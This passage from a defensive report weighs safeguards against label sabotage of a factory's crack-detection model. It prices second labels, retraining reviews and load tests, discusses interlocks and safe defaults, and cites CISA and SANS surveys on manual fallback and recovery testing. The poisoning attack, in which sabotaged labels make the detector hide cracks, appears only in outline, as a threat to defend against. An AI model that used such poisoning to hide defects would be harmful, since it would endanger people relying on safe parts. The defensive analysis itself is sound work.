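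At two hours per review and €60 an hour, these five reviews would cost A €600 a year. B would pay €31,200 because it retrains 52 times as often. B could retrain monthly instead and accept more drift. Or it could test each new model on a locked set of brackets that engineers have cut open, and ask for the full review only when the results change or the data come from a new source. The locked set would catch the attack only if it contained the kind of crack the attacker wants to hide.

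Anyone who approves a model should do so through a secure account. Plant staff often approve changes by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice, and one in five respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats had encountered deepfakes aimed at site personnel, according to Help Net Security.

*Independent interlocks*, such as a high-temperature switch that cuts the heating at the solvent plant, block a dangerous action whatever the software commands. CISA recommends separating safety systems from control systems on the network, so that an intruder who takes over one can't disable the other. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the share of incidents that affected safety rose from 8% to 13% in a year, which makes that separation more valuable.

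An interlock can also stop the plant when nothing is wrong. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders, in which unplanned downtime cost a mean of $288,563 an hour. At that rate, a one-hour false stop would cost more than B's expected yearly loss from the attack. But a bracket factory would probably lose far less than the large critical infrastructure operators in the survey.

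The bracket detector doesn't control anything dangerous, but it still needs a safe default for when its server stops responding. Factory A can let the brackets through, because they all go to the load test anyway. Factory B should divert them to a holding area, even though anyone who overloads the server can then stop deliveries.

### Which safeguard should B buy first?

The savings from different safeguards can't be added together, because they all reduce the same loss. The table therefore shows the effect of introducing three safeguards at B in turn, starting with the cheapest. The first is a second, independent label for 10% of the images. This is assumed to halve the attacker's access, and the retraining reviews are assumed to halve the chance of success.

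| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Saving when added in this order | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | €180,000 |
| Second labels for 10% of images | €5,200 | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| Review of every retraining | €31,200 | €45,000 | €45,000 |
| Load test on every bracket | €100,000 | €42,500 | €2,500 |

The load test would save €170,000 if B bought it first, but only €42,500 if B bought it after the other two. In that case, the test wouldn't pay for itself on this attack alone. B should probably buy the test anyway, because B ships 250 cracked brackets in an ordinary year.

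If the attempt rate were 1% instead of 5%, the second labels would save €18,000, still far more than they cost. The reviews would save only €9,000, much less than they cost. The case for second labels is therefore the strongest, and it doesn't depend on a good estimate of how often people sabotage labels.

At factory A, halving the attacker's access or chance of success would save €125 a year, less than the reviews cost. The factory would do better to make sure the load test keeps working, for instance by occasionally putting a cracked bracket on the line.

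### Can the plant run without the model?

Every safeguard can fail, so a plant also needs a way to work without the model. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds, for example a minimum level of model performance, for going back to a system without AI. They also want the plant's safety and emergency procedures to explain how to bypass or replace the model.

B might have people inspect the brackets if the detector misses more than two of 100 brackets with known cracks in a weekly check. If an inspector can check 200 an hour, inspecting 10,000 brackets a week would take 50 hours, so B needs two people who still know how to do it. B could keep them in practice by having them inspect 200 brackets every week, which takes an hour and provides another check on the detector.

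Central control software is harder to replace. Only 15% of practitioners surveyed considered their sites fully capable of managing without it for more than 48 hours, and another 34% considered theirs partially capable. Jason Christopher presented the survey on 10 November in SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026).

These are self-assessments, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey. The finding matters most for a plant that lets a model run the process and has removed the conventional controls the model replaced. That plant would have to fall back on manual operation, and most respondents couldn't say with confidence that manual operation would work at their own plants.

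Even 48 hours may not be long enough. Hinton reports that the facility or system was down for eight to 30 days in 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey, and for one to three months in another 11%. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) concludes from the 2025 attack on Collins Aerospace, which disrupted flights for weeks, that customers need a fast recovery or a manual fallback for critical systems that another company runs. This applies to B if the vendor that retrains its detector also hosts it.

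Managers may not know how weak their fallback is. SANS separately asked senior security leaders what would happen if an attacker fully compromised their office IT. According to Help Net Security, all who answered expected production to continue, and 38% expected it to continue indefinitely. The contrast with the practitioners is only suggestive, because the leaders were a smaller group of unstated size and answered a different question. In a 2023 SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. This doesn't show that manual capability has collapsed since then, because having a plan is easier than running safely for more than two days.

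Testing recovery plans seems to help. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and include control systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are expectations, not measured recoveries, and organisations that test may also be better run in other ways. Only 29% test every year, and 16% have never done so.

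SANS recommends testing with the operators who would have to run the plant by hand. Plant managers and frontline staff are required to attend only 58% of the leaders' incident exercises, compared with 83% for IT security staff. For a single model, the test can be as simple as switching it off for a shift when an experienced engineer is present and seeing what people do.
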